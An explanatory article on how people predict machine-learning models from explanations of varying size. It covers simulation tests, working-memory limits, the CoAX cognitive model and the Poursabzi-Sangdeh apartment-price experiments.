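# Whether people can understand high-dimensional model explanations, and how the number of dimensions affects simulation tests

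## What a model explanation is and how simulation tests measure understanding

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs, such as a loan application into a credit decision. A model explanation is a human-readable account of how the model reaches its outputs, such as a table of weights, a list of rules, or a picture with some regions highlighted. To find out whether people who read an explanation understand the model, researchers often use a simulation test, in which people predict what the model will do. The test measures simulatability, which is how well a person can make these predictions, with or without an explanation.

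Explanations vary widely in size. Suppose a buyer gets two explanations of a model that estimates apartment prices from thirty features, which are input quantities such as floor area. The model is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

The first explanation has two weights. Each bathroom adds $350,000, each square foot adds $1,000, and the buyer then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, that makes $1,015,000, which the buyer can calculate in about a minute with a pencil. The second explanation has all thirty weights. With a spreadsheet, the buyer can work out the model's exact output. Without one, it is much less clear what the buyer can do, since working memory holds only a few items at a time. The buyer might pick out the three or four largest weights and guess at the rest.

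A longer explanation may leave its reader worse at predicting the model than a shorter one, even if it contains everything in the shorter one. The longer explanation has greater faithfulness, meaning it more closely matches what the model computes. The shorter one has greater sparsity, meaning it uses fewer explanation dimensions, which are the separate quantities a reader has to take in.

The two weights come from a pricing model that Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed to people in the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. The experiments also included a second model that used eight features. For the same 925-square-foot apartment, the eight-feature model's output was $957,560. A buyer who used only the two weights to predict the larger model's output would miss by about $57,000. Whether that error matters depends on what the buyer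 wants the prediction for.

### What counts as a dimension

In a linear model with visible weights, it is natural to count each weight as one dimension. The buyer above had two to deal with, or three counting the subtraction at the end.

Most models are not linear, so they are often explained with feature attributions instead of weights. A feature attribution gives each feature a signed score for its contribution to one prediction. A weight is the same for every apartment, but an attribution can change from one apartment to the next. In the simplest version, bathrooms contribute $350,000 to the predicted price of an apartment with one bathroom and $1,050,000 to that of an apartment with three. Each scored feature is one dimension. The features are usually words in text and pixels or patches in images, so a complete attribution can contain thousands of scores. Researchers often show only some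 of them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested LIME, a method that fits a small linear model to the large model's behavior around one input, and limited each explanation to five features.

Rules and decision trees consist of conditions, such as "more than 800 square feet", and each condition is a dimension. In a tree, whether one condition is met determines which condition comes next.

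A concept-based explanation explains a prediction by naming things in the input, such as "bed" or "sky" in a photograph. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as mapping a model's internal computations to concepts that people can understand. Each concept counts as one dimension, even if it takes several words to convey. In their study of a model that sorts people by occupation, one concept behind the prediction "dentist" had a label that included the terms "Dentistry", "teeth" and "board-certified".

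Latent dimensions are the hardest kind to show people. Many models compress their data into a list of numbers, and each number in the list is a latent dimension. The dimensions have no built-in names. Some methods change these numbers step by step and show how the model's behavior changes. An interface can also give the reader one slider for each latent dimension, in which case the number of dimensions is the number of sliders.

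An explanation made of ten weights may not take the same amount of work to understand as one made of ten concepts, even though both have ten dimensions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, the typical examples against which some models match new cases. A prototype can hold far more information than a feature. They propose treating the form of an explanation's basic units, the number of units and the way the units are organized as separate factors, and testing each on people. The reader's background also matters. A clinician may take in a collection of diseases as "neurological disorder", which psychologists would call a chunk, a group of items that memory handles as a single unit, while a reader without the training has to take in each disease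 separately.

"High-dimensional" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the number of inputs to the model, the number of quantities the explanation shows, or the number of quantities a person must keep in mind at once to answer a question. All three are thirty for the thirty-weight explanation, but they often differ. A text classifier may have a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words as its inputs, while its LIME explanation shows five. The display can also include numbers the model doesn't use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed every participant eight properties of each apartment, so participants whose model used only two had six irrelevant numbers in view.

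A model's total size and the work needed to get one answer from it differ most in decision trees. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path from its top to any one answer, and suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes for that reason. A full tree of yes-or-no conditions ten levels deep contains 1,023 conditions, but any single apartment passes through only ten of them. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured the work needed for one answer by counting the operations a person has to carry out to run a model on a given input, and looked for the count beyond which people fail.

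What a person must keep in mind at once also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how to flip a decision tree's output may need to find only one condition on the path and change the input enough to cross its threshold. With a linear model, they have to work out how far the total is from the cut-off, and then how much a feature would have to change to make up the difference.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

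When Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote their proposal, researchers mostly defended an explanation method by showing that it was useful in some application, or by declaring a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then optimizing within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels: people doing real tasks, people doing simplified tasks, and formal measures that involve no people. Simulation tests belong to the middle level, where researchers can recruit laypeople instead of experts such as doctors.

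They described two such tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what change to the input would change the output.

Lipton had described the underlying idea a little earlier, writing that a model counts as fully understood only if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. By that standard, no family of models is fully understandable at every size, and a large enough linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a test that depended only on the quality of the explanation, whether that explanation was the model itself or a later account of a model too big to step through.

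Researchers have since used the name "counterfactual simulation" for two different tasks. Hase and Bansal edited the inputs and had people predict the model's output on the edited version, because this is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses this version. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) returned to something close to the original task by having participants choose one attribute of a wine or a mushroom and change it as little as possible to alter the model's answer. Scores on the two tasks are not comparable. When there are two possible outputs, people can predict the right one half the time by guessing, but this 50% baseline doesn't apply when they must choose both an attribute and how much to change it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues, whose main study had 340 participants, found that people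 were less accurate on their counterfactual task than on forward simulation.

### One test from training to scoring

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a forward-simulation experiment in which 200 people, recruited online, saw curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into Class A and Class B. Each curve had 200 points. A stretch of 30 points somewhere in the curve contained a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), and the rest was random movement with bumps of about the same height. There was no actual AI. The researchers fixed the classifications in advance, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would look like.

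On each trial, the participant saw a curve overlaid with a heatmap, whose colors marked the points that had supposedly mattered most to the AI. The participant chose A or B, and the next screen showed the AI's answer. After 20 of these trials, the participant completed 20 test trials without being shown the AI's answers. The score was the fraction of test predictions that matched the AI's answers, so a participant who matched the AI on 16 curves scored 0.80. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would score about 0.50.

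The heatmap showed participants where to look but not whether that spot held a peak or a valley, so they could not read the answer off the explanation. This precaution is necessary because, as Hase and Bansal pointed out, forward simulation in its original form is trivial for many explanation methods. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the model's predicted probability.

Baer and colleagues varied how accurately the heatmap was placed. With perfectly placed heatmaps, the average score was 0.69, but one cluster of participants scored high and another scored near chance. The number of dimensions would not have predicted the low-scoring cluster. The curve had 200 inputs, each shaded by the heatmap, but a participant who understood the heatmap needed to examine only one highlighted region.

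### How researchers score the answers

When the model's output is a category, the usual score is simulation accuracy:

simulation accuracy = (number of items on which the person's guess matches the model) ÷ (number of items)

For numerical outputs such as prices an exact match is too much to expect, so researchers measure a distance. If *m* is the model's output and *u* is the person's guess at it, then

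simulation error = |*m* − *u*|

averaged over the items. Neither score is compulsory. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) mentions both and notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability.

A high score alone does not show that the explanation did anything. People may have predicted the model just as well from examples, or from common sense. The quantity of interest is therefore a difference:

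effect of an explanation = simulation accuracy with it − simulation accuracy without it

For simulation error, the subtraction is reversed because lower is better. To measure this difference, Hase and Bansal in 2020 split their forward test into four phases. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods on movie reviews and tables of personal records, pooling results from forward and counterfactual tests. Of the ten combinations of method and data, only LIME on the tables produced a clear gain, raising accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline that averaged around 71 percent.

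Researchers in 2026 still subtract prediction accuracy without explanations from accuracy with them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests how well people and language models make predictions before and after they see explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a trained program called a simulated user makes all the predictions in place of human participants, and the score is the difference between its accuracy with and without explanations.

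### Predicting the model, predicting the truth, trusting and feeling sure

For each test apartment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants three questions, which measure different things that people often confuse. The participant first guessed what the model would predict. After seeing the model's prediction, the participant rated how likely it was to be right, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

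One apartment in the study had two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet. The model predicted a price of $2.0 million, rounded, and the real price was $2.53 million. If a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.8 million, the simulation error is $200,000. If the participant then sees the prediction and estimates the real price at $2.3 million, their error about the real price is $230,000. Their estimate also differs from the model's prediction by $300,000, which the researchers call deviation and which indicates how closely the person follows the model. Any of these three measures can be large while the others are small.

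Predicting the model and predicting the truth can require very different answers. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it predicted about $1.5 million, which is far too high. A participant who understood the model would answer $1.5 million when asked what the model would predict, and a good deal less when asked for the apartment's actual price. On ordinary apartments, though, someone who knows the market will often guess close to the model's prediction without having learned anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, and a person who always gives the true answer scores 50 percent. Language models used as simulated users can also give the true answer instead of predicting the model's, and Poché and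 colleagues found evidence that they do.

Trust is also different from understanding. A person may rely heavily on a model because it has a good record, or because the explanation looks professional, without being able to predict any of its outputs. For this reason, Baer and colleagues treat trust and understanding as distinct, and measured understanding.

People's feeling that they understand a model is a poor guide to how well they can predict its outputs. In one experiment, participants rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with simulation accuracy (0.24 at most). In the group whose heatmaps overlapped the right region by only 55 percent, average accuracy was 0.525, barely better than guessing, yet 37 percent agreed that they understood the AI. In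 2020, Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people's ratings of an explanation predicted whether they would get the next answer right, though their sample of 32 students was too small to rule out a modest link.

A good score reflects only part of understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) divides understanding into six groups of abilities: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Forward simulation tests predicting, and counterfactual simulation comes close to testing intervening. People can be worse at explaining than at either of these. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 people who had perfectly placed heatmaps matched the AI on at least 16 of the 20 curves. Of these, 12 could name the peaks and valleys that decided the class, nine described some other pattern,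 and two reported no pattern.

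## How people combine many features when they predict a model

A buyer who has all thirty weights of the apartment model but no spreadsheet will probably take a shortcut, such as adding up only the largest contributions or relying on the model's predictions for similar apartments. How well these shortcuts work depends partly on human memory and attention, and partly on how the model distributes weight across the features.

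Psychologists have measured limits on how many separate items a person can remember and how many variables a person can relate to one another at once. The second limit applies even when all the numbers are on the screen.

### How many items people can remember

People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits after hearing it once. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, made this number famous, but he also described a limit on how well people identify something by its magnitude alone. In one experiment, listeners heard single tones and gave each a number according to its pitch. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three possibilities, but often did when there were five or more, and Miller put the limit at about six. He called it "a fundamental mistake" to think that both limits come from the same process. The amount of information limits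 judgments of magnitude but hardly affects memory for a list, which depends on the number of items.

In another experiment, the tones varied in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, with five possible values for each. Listeners could tell about 150 kinds of tone apart, which is equivalent to little more than two levels per property. Miller concluded that people who judge more variables take in more overall but are less accurate on each one. Someone who glances at an explanation with many bars may likewise notice which way each bar points but have only a rough idea of its length.

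Seven is also too high for the number of separate things people can remember, because grouping items lets them remember more. Someone who sees the letters "fbicbsibmirs" and recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four chunks to remember instead of twelve letters. Miller describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith practiced renaming groups of zeros and ones as single numbers (1010 became 10) until he could repeat about 40 zeros and ones. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that prevented people from grouping items and found that they remembered about four chunks on average.

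The working memory limit of four items is an average over several kinds of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* lists spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, four to five for colors, and only one to two for shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, but a recent experiment also found a number near four. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) showed 61 adults a series of colors, symbols, grid positions and shapes, one item at a time. When the series had twelve items, in four groups of three, people remembered about 4.6 of them. When the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and no pauses between groups, recall of the later groups fell.

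These results apply to a person who studies a model's explanations and then has to predict its outputs without them, but not directly to a buyer reading thirty weights on a printed page. Cowan excluded experiments in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can report a few items, look again and report more. The buyer can also look back at the weights.

### Variables that people have to consider together

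Adding up thirty visible contributions one at a time is slow, but no step is hard, because the buyer has to remember only the running total and their place in the list.

Suppose features interact, so that an extra bathroom raises the price of a large apartment more than that of a small one, and this difference is bigger downtown than in the suburbs. To describe the pattern, a person has to consider bathrooms, floor area and location together. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* says such interactions place a heavy load on people because no subset of the variables is enough to interpret them correctly.

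In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain tested how many interacting variables people can handle. They showed 30 academics, who were used to reading this kind of data, graphs of interactions among two to five made-up variables and asked them to complete sentences describing each interaction. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three variables and four. With five variables, the participants did no better than chance. Some of them said "I kept losing information" or "I just lost track", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article about the experiment.

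The graphs accompanied the sentences, so the participants did not have to memorize the data. They only had to keep in mind how the variables related to one another. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) had already proposed measuring processing capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can handle instead of the number of items they can store.

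*Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people make such a problem easier. They can split it into parts and handle them in turn, or they can merge several variables into one. Speed, for example, merges distance and time. A driver who reads it from a dial can tell how fast the car is going, but not how the speed would change if the same trip took longer. Merging floor area and number of rooms into "size" also saves effort, but the reader of the explanation can no longer predict what happens when only one of them changes.

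The educational psychologist John Sweller makes a similar distinction in cognitive load theory, an account of how learning strains working memory. A student can learn foreign vocabulary one word at a time, but grammar has high "element interactivity" because the student must consider several words of a sentence together.

The number of dimensions in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty unless we also know whether the dimensions interact. Twenty contributions that add up may be easier to work with than five features whose effects all depend on one another. However, Halford, Baker and colleagues asked people to describe a whole pattern, which is harder than forward simulation of a single case. A person predicting the price of one large downtown apartment may only need to find the right bar on the graph.

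People can also overlook simple relations among a few visible values. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, showed people bar graphs of four or six values for 15 seconds. Each graph contained something improbable, such as a child who got shorter with age or a burger with fries that had fewer calories than the burger alone. Between 44 and 58 percent of viewers missed it when the two bars that revealed it were far apart, compared with 0 to 32 percent when the same bars were next to each other. The viewers answered after the graph had disappeared, so memory played some part, but that was true of both layouts.

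One reason is that the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of bars. Four bars make 6 pairs, ten make 45, and thirty make 435. A reader has to choose which pairs to compare, and the layout influences the choice.

Designers have turned these findings into a rule of thumb. *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types* includes the principle that a graph should not require people to balance more than about four pieces of information at once. This limit is sensible for a graph meant to show an interaction, but it would be too strict for a list of contributions that a reader can add up one by one.

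When a task has too many variables, people may ignore some of them. According to a University of Queensland (2005) news release about Halford's experiment, a worker "may revert to a simplified version of the task" and make the wrong decision as a result.

### What a person loses by adding only some contributions

The cost of dropping variables can be calculated for a simple case. What follows is an illustration and not data about people.

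Suppose a model adds up *d* contributions and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. The contributions are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so all are equally important. A person adds up only *k* of them, without mistakes, and applies the same rule to the partial total.

The model's total has variance *d* and the person's total has variance *k*. The two totals share *k* contributions, so their covariance is also *k*. Their correlation is

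*ρ* = *k* ÷ √(*k* × *d*) = √(*k*/*d*)

The next step is to find how often two totals with this correlation have the same sign. Two normally distributed totals with mean 0 can be pictured as the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where the angle between the lines has cosine *ρ*. The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. The chance of this is arccos(*ρ*)/π, so

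agreement = 1 − arccos(*ρ*)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√(*k*/*d*))/π

For a person who adds four contributions, the formula gives these results:

| Contributions in the model | Correlation between the totals | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 58% |

With 64 contributions, someone who adds four of them perfectly is only a little better off than someone who flips a coin.

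The result is different if a few contributions dominate. Suppose each contribution has half the variance of the one before. The first four then account for at least 15/16 of the total variance, and a person who adds only those four agrees with the model about 92 percent of the time, no matter how many others follow. Because the concentration of the contributions matters more than their number, a test that goes from eight features to sixty-four may show a steep drop in simulation accuracy with one model and hardly any with another.

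The table is for a person who uses the same four contributions every time. If they can instead see all 64 and pick the four largest for each new case, agreement rises from 58 to about 69 percent.

A person could also count how many contributions are positive and how many are negative, ignoring their sizes. When there are many equally important contributions, counting agrees with the model about 79 percent of the time, far better than adding only four of them. Counting works badly when a few contributions dominate, because it treats a negligible contribution the same as the largest one.

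### How people reason about five features

Psychologists call a prediction from several pieces of evidence a multiple-cue judgment. In *CoAX*, a separate paper from *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people make such judgments with model explanations. They first asked 20 university students to think aloud while predicting which of two labels an AI would give to cases such as wines. Each wine had five features: vinegar taint, sulfur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol.

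The students worked through two sessions of ten cases. In each case they predicted the AI's label from the features alone, predicted it again with an explanation if the session included one, and then saw the AI's answer. One kind of explanation was a signed feature attribution, with bars whose color showed which label each feature favored. The other was a set of importance scores, which are attributions with negative scores set to zero. Importance scores showed students how strongly a feature had supported the AI's answer, but not which answer that was.

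Students without an explanation usually relied on only a few of the five features. One student decided that vinegar taint was related to quality and ignored everything else. Another stopped considering pH after seeing a wine that seemed to show it made little difference.

Importance scores led to more varied reasoning. Some students looked at the features with the highest scores and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values. Others decided from experience which label each important feature favored and weighed the features against each other. A few guessed from patterns in the scores themselves, for example choosing Type 1 whenever vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol. This approach ignores the actual amounts of vinegar and alcohol, so the student has little basis for the guess. Some students found the scores confusing and went back to their few favorite features.

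With signed attributions, every student added up the bars in some way. They often looked at the shorter bars only when the longest ones gave a close result. One student noted that there was more blue than red. In terms of the calculation above, these students were adding the largest contributions or approximating the sum by counting.

### The CoAX memory model

Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned the strategies into a computer model of a human participant, also called CoAX. It contains a memory of past cases. When a new case comes up, each remembered case gets a similarity score

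*S* = exp(−α*D* + *A*), with *A* = −0.5 × ln(*t*)

Here *D* is the distance between the feature values of the two cases, and *t* is the time since the participant saw the old one. The number α sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The second formula describes forgetting. Since exp(*A*) equals 1/√*t*, a case four times as old counts half as much. If *A* falls below a threshold, the simulated participant can't recall the case.

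The probability of choosing a label is then

P(label) = (sum of *S* over remembered cases with that label) ÷ (sum of *S* over all remembered cases)

If the remembered Type 2 wines have similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 and the only remembered Type 1 wine has a similarity of 0.1, the simulated participant answers Type 2 with probability 0.9.

The strategies differ in what goes into this calculation. A participant who relies on a few fixed features compares cases on the *k* features that best separate the two labels. To find them, CoAX calculates for each feature

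*t*-statistic = |μ₁ − μ₂| ÷ √(*s*₁²/*N*₁ + *s*₂²/*N*₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the feature's averages among remembered cases with each label, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of cases. A participant who follows the importance scores uses the *k* highest-scoring features of the current case instead, and *D* is the average squared difference on those features. For a participant who looks for patterns in the scores, CoAX puts the scores in place of the feature values.

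Adding up contributions has its own equation:

P(label 1) = σ(ζ × Σ *aᵣyᵣ*)

In this formula, *aᵣ* is the importance of feature *r*, and *yᵣ* is +1 if the feature favors label 1 and −1 if it favors label 2. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and ζ sets how strongly the participant responds to it. Signed attributions show each *yᵣ* on the screen, but someone who has only importance scores must recall it from similar past cases.

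Suppose the importance scores are 4 for alcohol, 2 for sulphates and 1 for pH, and only alcohol favors label 1. The total is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so with ζ = 1 the simulated participant chooses label 1 with probability 0.73. If the participant misremembers the direction of alcohol, the total becomes −7 and the probability falls below 0.001, so one error about an important feature is enough to reverse the answer. A person who can see the sign avoids this error because they don't have to remember the direction.

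### How well CoAX matches people

The researchers then recruited 335 people online, after screening out 165 who failed questions about how to read the display. Each participant predicted an AI's answers on one of three datasets, about income, forest cover or wine, again with five features per case. Participants trained on ten cases in each of two sessions, and then took tests with and without the explanation. Their average simulation accuracy was:

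| Explanation during the test | Income | Forest cover | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Importance scores | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Signed attributions | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Signed attributions helped on all three datasets, though part of the gain is unsurprising because the bars nearly show the answer. Importance scores clearly helped only on the income dataset.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also report that training with explanations improved predictions after the explanations were removed, but the evidence for this is weaker. Of the six comparisons with people who never had explanations, only the one for importance scores on the wine data was statistically significant. On forest cover, the performance of people who had trained with signed attributions fell from 0.95 to 0.57 without them, so they had evidently learned to read the bars without learning much about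 the AI.

The researchers inferred each person's strategy by fitting CoAX to the answers from each test session and choosing the best match. When participants saw importance scores, 37 to 39 percent of sessions best fit the adding strategy, and 22 to 35 percent best fit the strategy of using a few fixed features and ignoring the explanation. Across the whole study, random guessing was the best fit for about 14 percent of participants. People who added up contributions were generally the most accurate.

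Participants who fit the fixed-feature strategy used 2.9 of the five features on average, and those who followed the highest importance scores used 2.3. These averages are consistent with Cowan's limit of four chunks, but they can't confirm it because the researchers allowed CoAX to use at most four features and the cases had only five.

They compared CoAX with three ordinary machine-learning programs that also imitated the participants (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbor method and a small neural network). They scored each one by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a program gives higher probability to the answers people chose, and is 0.69 for a program that always gives each of two answers a 50% chance.

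| Explanation | CoAX | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Importance scores | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Signed attributions | 0.31 | 0.43 |

CoAX matched people's answers most closely in every condition. But it also has more adjustable settings, and the researchers fitted them to the same answers they used to measure the match, which favors a flexible model. A second measure, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty for each setting, and lower is again better. On this measure, CoAX kept a small lead without explanations (26.0 against 26.7) and with importance scores (25.8 against 27.0), but with signed attributions it did worse than the neural network (25.7 against 21.3) and the nearest-neighbor method (22.3). The evidence that CoAX describes how people reason is therefore weakest for signed attributions.

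### Simulating people with one to nine features

The study with people used five features throughout, so it could not show how the number of features affects understanding. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to predict this effect by simulating 100 participants per condition, with one to nine features. The simulated participants had the same mix of strategies and the same settings as the real ones. The explanations were generated with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its features.

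Without an explanation, simulated accuracy fell as the number of features grew. It fell less with importance scores. With signed attributions it rose.

The fall is more likely to have the same source as the partial sum than to come from information overload, which the researchers suggest as a possible cause. CoAX has no mechanism for a long list to tire or confuse a simulated participant. Without an explanation, a simulated participant compares cases on at most four features, so as the list grows, it misses more of what determines the AI's answer. It also has to work out which features matter from the same small number of training cases, and picking the wrong ones is easier when there are nine candidates.

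Importance scores help with the choice because they show which features matter in the case at hand. The simulated participant still has to remember past cases or recall which label each feature favors, so accuracy still falls, but more slowly. Signed attributions remove the need to remember either. Each extra bar then adds information about the total without adding anything to remember, which would explain why accuracy rises.

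A second simulation fits this account. When the researchers varied the number of training cases from one to thirteen, accuracy without explanations rose at first and then leveled off. With signed attributions, accuracy was high from the start and barely changed, because there was almost nothing to learn.

These predictions come from a computer model, and nobody has checked them against people who saw more or fewer than five features. Bin Rawshan and colleagues call them hypotheses for later studies. The same team has since applied the approach to rules as well as weights in another model, CoXAM.

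The prediction about signed attributions is the most doubtful of the three. The equation for that strategy adds up every bar, however many there are, but the list of settings also includes a limit of one to four features for it. The students who thought aloud often looked only at the longest bars. If people do the same with longer lists, their accuracy should eventually fall. An experiment with nine features might not reveal this, because a person who adds only the four largest of nine equally important contributions still agrees with the model about 90 percent of the time.

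## Linear models with two and eight features

Years before CoAX, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of features in four experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 human participants in total. They preregistered every experiment, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data, and published the final results in 2021.

When people could see the weights, they predicted a two-feature model's output much better than an eight-feature model's. But they didn't use the two-feature model any better, and those shown the two-feature model were the most likely to accept its mistake on one unusual apartment.

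### Two models that give the same prices

The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Four groups used a linear model that had either two or eight features and either visible or hidden weights. A fifth group estimated prices without a model.

A model with more features usually makes different predictions, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the number of features or to the predictions. To avoid this problem, the researchers fitted a two-feature model to apartment sales on New York's Upper West Side, then made an eight-feature model by keeping the weights for bathrooms and floor area and fitting weights for six more features. Each model explained 82 percent of the variance in prices. For training and ordinary testing, the researchers used only apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded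 to the nearest $100,000, and they showed participants the rounded prediction.

Everyone therefore saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and, with one exception described below, the same predicted prices. Only the presentation of the model differed. Participants who weren't shown the weights knew which features the model used, but had to work out how it used them from examples.

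All participants first saw ten training apartments with their actual sale prices, and participants who had a model also saw its predictions. They then moved on to twelve test apartments. For each one, participants with a model guessed its prediction before seeing it, and then estimated the sale price.

### One prediction with two weights and with eight

One of the test apartments had two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet. With the two-feature model, the calculation is

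2 × $350,000 + 1,240 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,680,000

The eight-feature model needs six more multiplications. The weights below follow from the features and predictions that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list for their apartments.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2 | +$350,000 | +$700,000 |
| Square feet | 1,240 | +$1,000 | +$1,240,000 |
| Bedrooms | 2 | +$90,000 | +$180,000 |
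| Total rooms | 4.5 | −$25,000 | −$112,500 |
| Days on the market | 14 | −$200 | −$2,800 |
| Maintenance fee, in dollars | 906 | −$110 | −$99,660 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.178 | +$100,000 | +$17,800 |
| Miles to a school | 0.225 | +$100,000 | +$22,500 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | −$260,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$1,685,340** |

Both results round to $1.7 million, which is also what the apartment sold for.

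The six extra contributions nearly cancel out, leaving only $5,340. The same is roughly true of the other ordinary test apartments. A participant who had the eight-feature model but used only bathrooms, square feet and the fixed adjustment would have missed the displayed predictions by about $27,000 on average. The full calculation would have been no more accurate, missing by about $31,000 on average because the displayed figures were rounded.

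But the shortcut wasn't obvious. A weight of $1,000 per square foot looks small next to $100,000 per mile until the participant multiplies it by the number of square feet. Some weights also go against common sense, since the predicted price falls with each additional room and rises with distance from the subway. A participant who added $25,000 per room instead of subtracting would overshoot the model's prediction for this apartment by $225,000.

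### How well people predicted the two models

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants. The researchers divided prices and maintenance fees by ten to bring them closer to typical American levels, in case New York prices had confused people. The average simulation errors on the ten ordinary apartments were:

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $12,000 |
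| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $26,000 |

People given the visible two-feature model did best, as the researchers had predicted. Their advantage over the other three groups was about twelve times its standard error in the first experiment (*t*(994) = −12.06) and about ten times in the second (*t*(594) = −10.41), far too large to be due to chance.

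Adding features increased the error more when people could see the model's weights. In the first experiment, going from two features to eight added $129,000 to the error when the weights were visible, roughly doubling it, and $33,000 when they were hidden.

An error of $261,000 is nearly ten times what the two-term shortcut would have produced. People must therefore have done something worse than leave out contributions. They may have estimated the total without calculating it, or given too much importance to features that barely affect the price. Even with two visible weights, the average error was far above the $27,000 that correct arithmetic would have given, so many participants probably didn't do the sum.

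Participants who saw the eight-feature model's weights had the highest error in both experiments. The researchers tested this difference only after seeing the data, and found that it was large (*t*(994) = 7.96 in the first experiment and *t*(594) = 7.23 in the second). But the test compares this group with the other three combined, including the one that had the easy two-feature model, so it doesn't establish that people would have done better with the eight weights hidden.

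The $22,000 gap between the two eight-feature groups is the relevant one for judging whether showing all eight weights did harm. The published averages and test results imply that this gap is only about twice its standard error. The corresponding $4,000 gap in the second experiment is about three times its standard error. Together, the two experiments make it likely that showing all eight weights did some harm, but the evidence is much weaker than a *t* of 7.96 suggests. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have released their data and code, so readers can run the exact comparison.

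### Whether people followed the model when it helped

The models helped people predict the prices of ordinary apartments. In the first experiment, people without a model missed the sale price by $331,000 on average, while the groups with a model missed it by $232,000 to $248,000. The model's average error was about $180,000, so participants would have done better by always copying its prediction.

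People who had the visible two-feature model did not follow it more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature model, though the researchers had expected them to. Final estimates differed from the model's prediction by $155,000 in the first group and $151,000 in the second (*t*(994) = 0.67, *p* = 0.5), and the second experiment gave the same result. In the first experiment, participants with the visible two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

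The result is understandable because every participant with a model saw its prediction before estimating the sale price, so being able to calculate the prediction themselves gave them no additional information about it. Knowing the formula could help them only to judge when to trust the prediction.

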